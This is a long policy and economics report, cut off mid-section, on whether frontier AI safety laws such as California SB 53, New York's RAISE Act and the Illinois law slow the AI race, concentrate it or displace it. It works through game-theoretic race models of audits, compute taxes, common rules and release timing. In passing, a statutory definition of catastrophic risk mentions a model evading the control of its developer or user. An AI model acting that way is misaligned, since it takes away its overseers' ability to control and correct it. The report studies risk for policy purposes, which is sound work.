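# Does Safety Regulation Slow the AI Race or Change Who Is in It?

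## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Safety regulation of frontier AI means the laws, government orders and formal agreements intended to make the companies that build the most capable AI models guard against very large harms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law of this kind to take effect, has applied only since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration has mostly opposed state rules, which it regards as an obstacle to winning a global AI race, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

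Whether safety rules slow the AI race is a separate question from whether they are good rules. A rule might make every company go more carefully. Or it might leave the pace unchanged but drive out small companies, or send the work to places where the rule does not apply.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Outsiders have difficulty telling which models exceed it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The list included none from Anthropic or Google, though both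 are clearly frontier developers. A count based on public estimates can therefore miss companies that a law is meant to cover.

Racing means going faster, or spending less on safety, than a developer would if its rivals were not competing to be first. For example, if a company would test a new model for six months without rivals but tests it for only two with a rival close behind, the four-month reduction is due to racing. Releasing models quickly is not racing in itself, because a company may do so when its tools improve. The question is hard in large part because nobody can observe how long the company would have tested without rivals.

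Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from advanced AI, such as mass casualties or loss of human control. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025, in the AGORA legal database) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier text of the bill that Illinois later passed, sets the same thresholds.

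### The tools, and the costs they impose

The lightest of the main regulatory tools is a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each developer writes its own plan, so the law sets no common standard for how safe a model has to be. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for the fuller duties.

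An audit is an independent examination of a developer's models or safety practices. The Illinois law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have one every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This is a compliance audit, which checks whether a company meets its obligations and is a smaller job than judging whether a model is safe.

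A licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before it trains or releases a model. None of the three state laws requires one. Illinois comes closest, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), because a covered company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. That is closer to registration, since no official has to approve the model. A power to block releases also differs from a licence, because the developer can release a model without approval unless the government objects.

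What matters for the race is the kind of cost a tool imposes.

- A fixed compliance cost does not grow with how much a developer builds or how fast it goes. An invented figure shows why size matters: a duty costing $10 million a year takes 2 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.1 per cent from one earning $10 billion. New York's charge on large developers, which pays for the state's oversight, may work this way.
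- The marginal cost of speed is the extra cost a developer bears for going a little faster. SB 53 has a small element of this, because the transparency report falls due with every new or substantially modified model, and a company that releases twice as often writes twice as many.
- Delay is a wait before training or release. In August 2026 Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a federal review reported to last 30 days, during which even the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model. A wait like that holds up the company's internal use of a model as well as its sales.

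The same tool can burden companies in different ways. An audit is a fixed cost if the auditor comes once a year whatever the company does. If each new model needs its own audit, a company that releases models faster pays more. If the model also cannot go out until the auditor finishes, the audit delays its release.

### Three outcomes and their signs

Regulation may slow developers down. The simplest sign is a longer time between releases, but release dates alone can mislead because a company can use a model internally while delaying its release. Slower development would lower catastrophic risk if developers spent the added time on testing and safeguards.

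Safety regulation may leave fewer developers at the frontier. This is called concentration, and it is measured by a fall in the number of frontier developers or a rise in the share of activity held by the largest. Concentration could raise or lower risk. Having fewer companies means fewer places where something can go wrong and perhaps less pressure to race, but it also leaves more power with those that remain, and two companies may race harder than five.

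Regulation may cause displacement, the movement of activity outside the rules. The most direct sign is a change in where models are trained. Work can also move without crossing a border, to a company below a revenue threshold or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter it. The leakage rate is the increase in activity outside a rule's reach divided by the decrease inside it. If covered developers train ten fewer models and others train four more, the rate is 0.4. A rate above 1 means the rule has increased total activity. Even a low rate can be bad for safety if the work goes to developers who take less care.

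These effects can happen together. A mandatory 30-day wait could slow the largest companies, lead a smaller one to give up on frontier models, and push some customers to a foreign supplier. Fortune reported a similar concern among open-weight developers, who did not know whether they could submit models to the federal review. Some argued that customers might turn to closed models that appeared to have government approval.

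Each sign also changes for reasons unrelated to regulation. A chip shortage lengthens the time between releases, rising training costs reduce the number of developers, and cheap electricity attracts data centres. A change in a sign is evidence about a rule's effect only when compared with what would have happened without the rule.

### The rules in force and in draft

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Legislators dropped an audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) records, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law could become stricter without a new vote because it lets a new office in the state's Department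 of Financial Services make rules, as the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

Illinois followed in July 2026. According to Dunne (2026), the three state laws appear to be coordinated, with shared scope and definitions, and Illinois adds the only audit mandate in the country. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three have provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three also let a developer meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

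The EU's rules cover more models. According to CSIS, developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations have basic documentation and copyright duties. At 10^25 or more, a tenth of California's threshold, developers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and secure their systems. The European AI Office can also place individual smaller models in the upper tier. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail and calls for outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts.

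Federal action in the United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to models before release, and in August the administration reportedly completed the framework for this access without publishing it. The administration had also placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls that use of export controls unprecedented and reports that it forced the models' removal from public access. Anthropic had not agreed to these controls, whereas participation in the framework is voluntary.

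On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

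The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is one of two main drafts in Congress. It would have the leading developers audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That report and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) both describe a three-year override of state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports instead that the Act would leave listed state measures in place, including the Illinois bill, so the reports disagree about how far the override reaches.

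The Senate draft goes further. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court, according to a Reuters account cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

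| Rule | Whom it covers | Audit or licence? | Limit on speed? | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Neither | No | In force since January 2026 | AGORA, DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Neither | No | In force from January 2027 | CSIS, Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Annual audit above $500 million revenue; filing and fee, but no licence | No | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Latham & Watkins, DLA Piper |
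| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models from 10^23 operations; heavier duties from 10^25 or by designation | No licence; outside evaluation only under the voluntary Code | No | Duties in force since August 2025 | CSIS |
| Federal pre-release review | Developers that choose to take part | Government testing; no formal licence | Reported 30-day review | Framework complete but unpublished, August 2026 | Fortune, CSIS |
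| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA | External audit, voluntary | No | Signed September 2026; no legal force | Mascellino |
| Great American AI Act | Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind | Audit twice a year | None reported | House draft, June 2026 | Tech Times, Roll Call |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Power to block a release; who would run the tests is in dispute | None reported, but a block would stop a release | No text by mid-September 2026; talks then stalled | Stan, Everett and Gold |

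Two further state bills were at earlier stages in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows California's thresholds. Michigan H.B. 4668 would require outside audits and would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million for all models over the previous year. A much stricter California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

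No rule in the table caps how fast a developer may train or how much compute it may use. Most of the costs are fixed or nearly fixed, and the clearest source of delay is a voluntary review. None of the rules is a common rule, a limit that binds every developer in the race at the same time. The state laws come closest, but they leave the smallest developers with few duties. California's legislators did this to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but they wrote into SB 53 that such companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation might then be needed.

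### Why nobody can run the experiment

A clean test would randomly place half of several dozen similar frontier developers under a rule and compare the two halves a few years later, but there are not that many such developers. Even if there were, the comparison would fail because the developers are racing each other. The unregulated half would speed up or relax in response to the rule's effect on the others, so it would no longer show how companies behave without the rule.

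Comparing the same companies before and after a law also makes it hard to isolate the law's effect. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law changed less for them than its text suggests. The export controls, the executive order and the accord then arrived within four months in 2026, while AI tools were speeding up the developers' own work. The harm the laws are meant to prevent is rare by definition, so a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a rule had worked.

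Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait too long. They regard SB 53 partly as a way to produce the missing evidence, and from January 2027 California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until such records build up, most of the evidence is indirect. Economic models can show which rules would change a developer's choices if their assumptions about its aims are right. Experiments and simulated races let researchers observe choices, usually with little at stake. Evidence from other regulated industries covers firms with real money at risk, but in different businesses. AI developers' own record is the most direct evidence, but it covers only eleven months of one state's law. The companies also make predictions,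 but they have an interest in the answer. Because these sources go wrong for different reasons, a result that appears in several of them deserves more trust than a striking result in one.

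## Race models: which rules make developers slow down

Economists model a race by writing down what each developer stands to gain and lose, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would benefit from changing only its own. In these models, a rule slows the race only if it changes a developer's best choice. Many rules cost developers money without changing that choice.

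*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started the literature on AI races with a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

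How much care the teams take depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In one example, two teams have capabilities that could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. At an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance is zero. The danger comes from the gap in payoff between winning and losing, an idea that later models keep. But the teams choose only once and the model does not include time, so it cannot show how a rule would affect speed.

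### What a developer weighs before taking another month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds time to the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each chooses the share that goes to capability research for the whole period. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. When capability research gets 50 per cent, the period lasts 18 months.

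The developers share the danger, because a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all of them would have earned. The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, comes partly from having a model of a given capability in use and partly from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both parts grow with capability and shrink as safety researchers learn more. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at each level. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 75 per cent.

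The developers compete for a prize, which is commercial leadership at the end of the period. Survivors keep their ordinary business value whether or not they win, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. Five symbols describe the decision:

- N is the number of developers, which is three.
- r is the discount rate, the amount by which a developer values money less for each month it has to wait. It is 0.25 per cent a month.
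- κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the industry would be worth at the end. It is one half.
- V is the value of a month: how much the total hazard over the period falls for each month of delay when all the developers slow down together.

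Suppose a developer level with its two rivals considers taking one more month. It loses r, or 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff, because the money comes later. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 per cent. The total loss is 2.75 per cent. In return the hazard falls, but the developer's own models produce only one third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only V/N. It accepts the month if V/N is at least 2.75 per cent. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition:

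V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With the baseline numbers, Nr is 0.75 per cent and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 per cent, so a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if V is at least 8.25 per cent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Under a common rule, all three developers are delayed together and their odds of winning don't change. The industry also counts the whole reduction in hazard, so the condition is V ≥ r, or 0.25 per cent a month, which is one thirty-third of the racing threshold.

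Gan assumes that developers put half their compute into research and sets κ to the value that produces this share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest has to be to explain a race that fast. Without the prize, developers would put 0.33 per cent of compute into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. If the prize stayed but each developer had to count all the hazard from its own research, the research share would be 3.1 per cent and the chance of catastrophe 33 per cent. A liability law could in principle have an effect similar to this second change, though a developer destroyed by a catastrophe could not pay damages.

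### Why a fixed cost does not slow a developer that stays

Gan's model contains no compliance costs, but adding one is easy. Let U be a developer's expected payoff, which depends on its research share x. Suppose a law makes the developer pay an amount F whatever its speed. It now maximises U − F. Differentiating with respect to x gives:

d(U − F)/dx = dU/dx

F drops out because it does not depend on x, so the best research share and the 8.3 per cent threshold stay the same. A fixed compliance cost, such as the price of a yearly audit, therefore cannot slow a developer that stays in the race. If F is larger than what the developer expects to earn, it leaves and N changes.

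The result holds only if the developer has enough money. A developer short of cash might have to pay F out of its research budget, which would slow it down. The result also depends on when the payment falls due. If F comes out of the business value that a developer keeps whether or not it wins, the prize becomes a larger part of what is at stake. A cost equal to a tenth of that value would raise π from 0.50 to about 0.53 and the threshold from 8.3 to 8.6 per cent, so the developer would go slightly faster. Real compliance costs are probably a much smaller part of a leading developer's value, so the effect would be tiny.

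A duty with a fixed cost can still slow a developer if the duty itself limits speed. For example, if the safety plan that a developer must follow under SB 53 requires training to stop when a model reaches a certain capability, the plan limits the developer's speed, though the developer can revise it.

The result is different for a cost that rises with speed. Let m be the extra cost of arriving one month sooner, as a share of the developer's expected payoff. The same differentiation now gives:

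V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π − Nm

If m is 1 per cent, the threshold falls from 8.25 to 5.25 per cent, and the developer accepts delays that it would have refused before. A charge on research compute or an audit of every new model would work this way.

### A charge on compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effect of raising the price of compute, which a government could do with a tax. Each developer buys compute at a set price and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning, and safety work lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone.

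A higher price for compute makes developers buy less of it for both safety and performance, so whether the world becomes safer depends on which loss matters more. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price raises the chance of a safe outcome only if θ > α/β, where α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

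Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and a tax makes a developer halve both kinds of spending. The odds that it avoids a disaster rise by about 41 per cent if θ is 2, but fall by about 16 per cent if θ is 0.5. Nobody has good measurements of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many chosen values instead of proving them, and the developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race.

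The comparison with Gan suggests taxing capability research but not safety research. That would be hard to enforce, because both use the same chips and a developer could report capability research as safety research. Subsidies have problems too. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a modest subsidy to one developer can make matters worse. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race.

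### Audits that raise safety spending

An audit costs a developer money, but it might also make the developer spend more on safety. Gan tests the effect of this by forcing all three developers to raise their safety share while leaving them free to choose their research share.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on research in the race | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance under a common rule on research |
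|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising safety spending fivefold lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent, but it also leads developers to speed up research, which offsets part of the added safety. They speed up because, with more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less hazard, while the reward for arriving early stays the same.

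The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive rather than increasing the amount of it. If each month of safety work yielded a quarter more knowledge and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But developers raise their research share to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race. The numbers probably overstate how much audits help, because they are based on the assumption that auditors can force every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety. The compliance audits that Illinois requires include no such requirement.

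Halving κ, so that an early lead counted for half as much, would cut research to 8 per cent of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent, a bigger reduction than fivefold safety spending achieves. Gan does not say which policy could halve κ, but it would be lower if customers could easily switch to a model released later.

### A common rule on research

The best common rule for the three developers together gives a chance of catastrophe of about 6 per cent. It is an extremely strict rule. Each developer may use only 0.06 per cent of its compute for capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18. Looser limits achieve less:

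| Research share that the rule allows | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no effective limit) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for 28 and 33 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the rest are Gan's own. Halving research compute delays arrival by only about four months. Progress depends on the square root of research compute, so half the compute still gives about 70 per cent of the speed. Each developer's compute also doubles every six months, so a developer that slows down does its later research with far more chips.

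The rule in the 7.7 per cent row is the best option if governments will accept no more than a year's delay. It leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, somewhat lower than in the strictest audit case. A moderate common rule therefore does about as well in this model as a demanding safety requirement. Reducing the chance to 6 per cent would take something close to a halt.

The rule must also be binding. At a research share of 0.06 per cent, one more month of delay is worth 0.25 per cent, but a developer deciding alone would demand 8.3 per cent to accept it. Each developer would speed up if it could, so a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Restraint by a single developer also achieves much less than the same restraint by all three.

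### If the danger is smaller

A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is a very high estimate. Gan repeats the calculation with 25 per cent, again choosing κ so that developers put half their compute into research. The racing threshold falls to 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the common rule's 0.25 per cent. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 per cent, with developers putting 0.72 per cent of their compute into research. This reduction is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier calculation.

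The prize also matters less when the risk is low. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap in the high-risk case and 69 per cent in the low-risk case. Removing it after making developers account for all the hazard they create closes 39 and 20 per cent, respectively. The order matters because the prize and the hazard developers ignore multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 per cent of the gap when the risk is high and 44 per cent when it is low. Policies that reduce the reward for winning therefore look more promising the more dangerous the technology is.

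The calculation breaks down if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 per cent, because developers would then put more than half their compute into research even with no prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give lower medians, of 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher. If that figure were 5 per cent, a month of delay at the racing pace would be worth 0.31 per cent, barely above the 0.25 per cent at which developers acting together would stop slowing. A government that counted everyone's losses, not only the developers', would have more reason to go slowly.

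### Audits that show rivals where they stand

Auditors also produce information, and the models lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should have it. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both.

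Making capabilities public can raise the risk of disaster because teams that learn they are nearly level see that a small cut in safety could win the race. When capabilities are secret, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and a weak team rarely wins. With less enmity between teams, secrecy can be more dangerous than openness. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when all capabilities are public. The chance is lowest, at 50 per cent, when no team knows any capability, including its own, but no regulator can bring that about.

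In this model the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also lets luck affect the outcome. Competitors then compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, and may compete harder if they discover a narrow one. According to Jensen and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that public knowledge lowers risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

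Neither model lets a competitor react to what it sees, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from a full pause to the maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparation, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, and a growing danger once the leading firm passes it. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

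The outcome depends on the hazard. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers it, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing if they start level. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are possible. In that range, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, even though both would earn more by pacing. A regulator could help just by making each firm confident that the other will slow down.

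Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms keep new models secret for a while before releasing them. A longer lag lets a firm that abandons pacing build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Whatever the lag, pacing fails at low hazard and survives at high hazard. At intermediate hazard, it survives only if the lag is short enough. An audit that promptly revealed internal models could sustain pacing in that case.

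In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop racing but cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point in every equilibrium. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices. In a worked example with a discount rate of 10 per cent per period and a disaster hazard rate of 1 per period, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium when a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to detect. Faster detection brings the firms closer to the point where they would stop with perfect information.

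Faster detection is not always better, though. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be reckless and never stop. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, but a firm also loses less by continuing until its rival has visibly stopped. In the same example, suppose each firm believes there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. Both can still stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. Between about 2.3 and 0.6 periods, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. A regulator that improved detection only part of the way could therefore make things worse.

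The two views partly concern different facts about rivals. Armstrong and colleagues describe a danger that comes from knowing how close a rival is, while the benefit in the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh comes from knowing whether a rival has sped up or stopped. A rule could try to reveal only whether a rival has sped up or stopped. For example, an auditor could quickly confirm that each developer is within a speed limit without publishing how capable its models are. None of these race models tests such a rule, and rivals might guess a good deal about capability from the auditor's findings.

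Publishing research slows the race much more than publishing an audit result. Gan finds that if every developer released all its capability findings immediately, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's models, so each would take the whole hazard into account. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

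### Rules about release

A government could regulate when developers release models instead of how fast they develop them. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products get better and safer with more development time. The first to release takes more than half the market, so both release too early. In the main example, the first mover gets 70 per cent of the market and the firms release after 0.38 units of time, while the best date for society is 2.64.

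A minimum quality standard solves this problem completely, because neither firm may release before its product reaches the right quality, so a firm gains nothing by racing. A tax on unsafe releases helps only partly, because the reward for being first remains. It moves the release date to 0.78 and closes 54 per cent of the welfare gap.

Qi also argues that mandatory delays backfire. Under such a rule, a firm must announce that its model is finished and then wait before releasing it. The government freezes the model during the wait, as drug regulators do with drugs, so its quality cannot improve. According to Qi, firms respond by announcing earlier. With a wait of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19 and still release at 0.38, and quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qi adds that the result does not hold if firms can keep improving the model while they wait.

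The argument has a flaw, because in the paper's own profit formula the wait multiplies every possible payoff by the same number, e^(−rΔ), where Δ is the length of the wait. Comparisons between payoffs don't change, so each firm should announce at 0.38, the date it would otherwise have released. The model would come out 0.19 later with the same quality. The same holds in Gan's contest, where only differences in arrival dates affect the odds, so a wait that applies equally to everyone gives nobody a new reason to hurry. A delay could still backfire if a competitor outside the rule planned to release on a fixed date, because the regulated firms would have to finish earlier to keep up. The paper describes itself as preliminary, and its result on delays is weak evidence against a waiting period like the reported 30-day federal review.

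The result on standards has a simpler basis, but it depends on a regulator being able to measure safety and on better models being safer. In Gan's model, more capable AI models are more dangerous, and the danger begins before release. A standard that applied only at release would still let a developer build a dangerous model and use it internally.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument about fixed costs does not depend on Gan's numbers. It assumes only that the cost does not change with speed and that the developer can afford it. The other results are less robust.

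In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it cannot slow down when a rival does or threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows both responses, and they find that firms can sometimes pace themselves without government intervention. A common rule might therefore not need to be as strong as Gan's model implies, provided developers can see what their rivals are doing and the danger is high enough to frighten them.

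The model also ignores the money that developers earn from customers during the race. Moving compute from customers to research therefore costs developers nothing, so in the 25 per cent safety case they put all their remaining compute into research and serve no customers, which no real company would do. Including revenue would make research more expensive, since a chip that is training a model can't serve paying customers. But better models also earn more, so revenue could lead developers to do either more or less research.

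The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario and are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the calibration illustrative. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with κ unchanged, developers would put 8 per cent of compute into research and the chance of catastrophe under racing would be 49 per cent. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make developers choose a 50 per cent share, and at the usual κ they would put all their compute into research except the 5 per cent for safety.

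The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. Gan sets the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, figures that also come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. If safety researchers can make progress only by studying the newest AI models, a slower race would teach them less than Gan assumes. With no safety learning, V is negative at every research share. Each extra month then only prolongs the danger, so developers would not slow down, either when racing or under a common rule.

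## Race models: fewer developers, or developers outside the rules

A fixed cost does not slow a developer that stays in the race, but it can cause one to leave. A rule can also apply to some developers and not others, which changes the position of all of them. Economists' models differ on whether a race with fewer developers is safer, mainly because they assume different sources of danger.

### How the size of the field affects safety

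*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

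If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a certain number of firms, which the paper calls the critical market size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, is that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds the same in a race between countries, because a catastrophe that each would suffer anyway does not affect its decision.

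More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, they also lower the chance that AGI is catastrophic, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed, but above it they raise that chance.

A simplified race with the same ingredients shows how this can happen. Suppose each of N firms spends a share x of its resources on speed, and its AGI then causes a disaster with probability x. The first firm to arrive wins a prize V if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every firm D, and firms care less about payoffs that are further away. A firm's best choice of x satisfies:

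V − 2(V + D)x = U

U is a firm's expected payoff from the race as a whole. The higher U is, the less the firm spends on speed, because it has more to lose by ending the race with a reckless win. If U is positive, extra resources bring the payoff sooner, which raises U and makes firms more careful. If U is negative, extra resources bring the disaster sooner, which lowers U and makes firms take more risks for speed. The effect reverses at N = 2 + V/D.

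If a disaster costs a firm half as much as the prize is worth, the switch comes at four firms. The table gives the chance of disaster in that case. In the middle column, a firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI, and firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

| Number of firms | Resources halved | Baseline resources | Resources doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
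| 2 | 31.9% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.2% | 35.8% | 36.2% |

A compliance cost that used up half of every firm's resources would move the race one column to the left. Disaster would become slightly more likely with two firms and slightly less likely with eight, and in both cases AGI would take about twice as long to arrive. That delay matters little here because nobody in the simplified race learns anything by waiting, but it could matter a lot if safety research improves with time, as Gan assumes.

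Actual compliance costs are far less than half a frontier developer's budget, so this drain on resources would be tiny. A cost that makes firms leave has a larger effect. If eight firms, each with half the baseline resources, merged into two, each with double the baseline, total resources would stay the same and the chance of disaster would fall from 35.2 to 29.7 per cent.

### Gan's results for two to five developers

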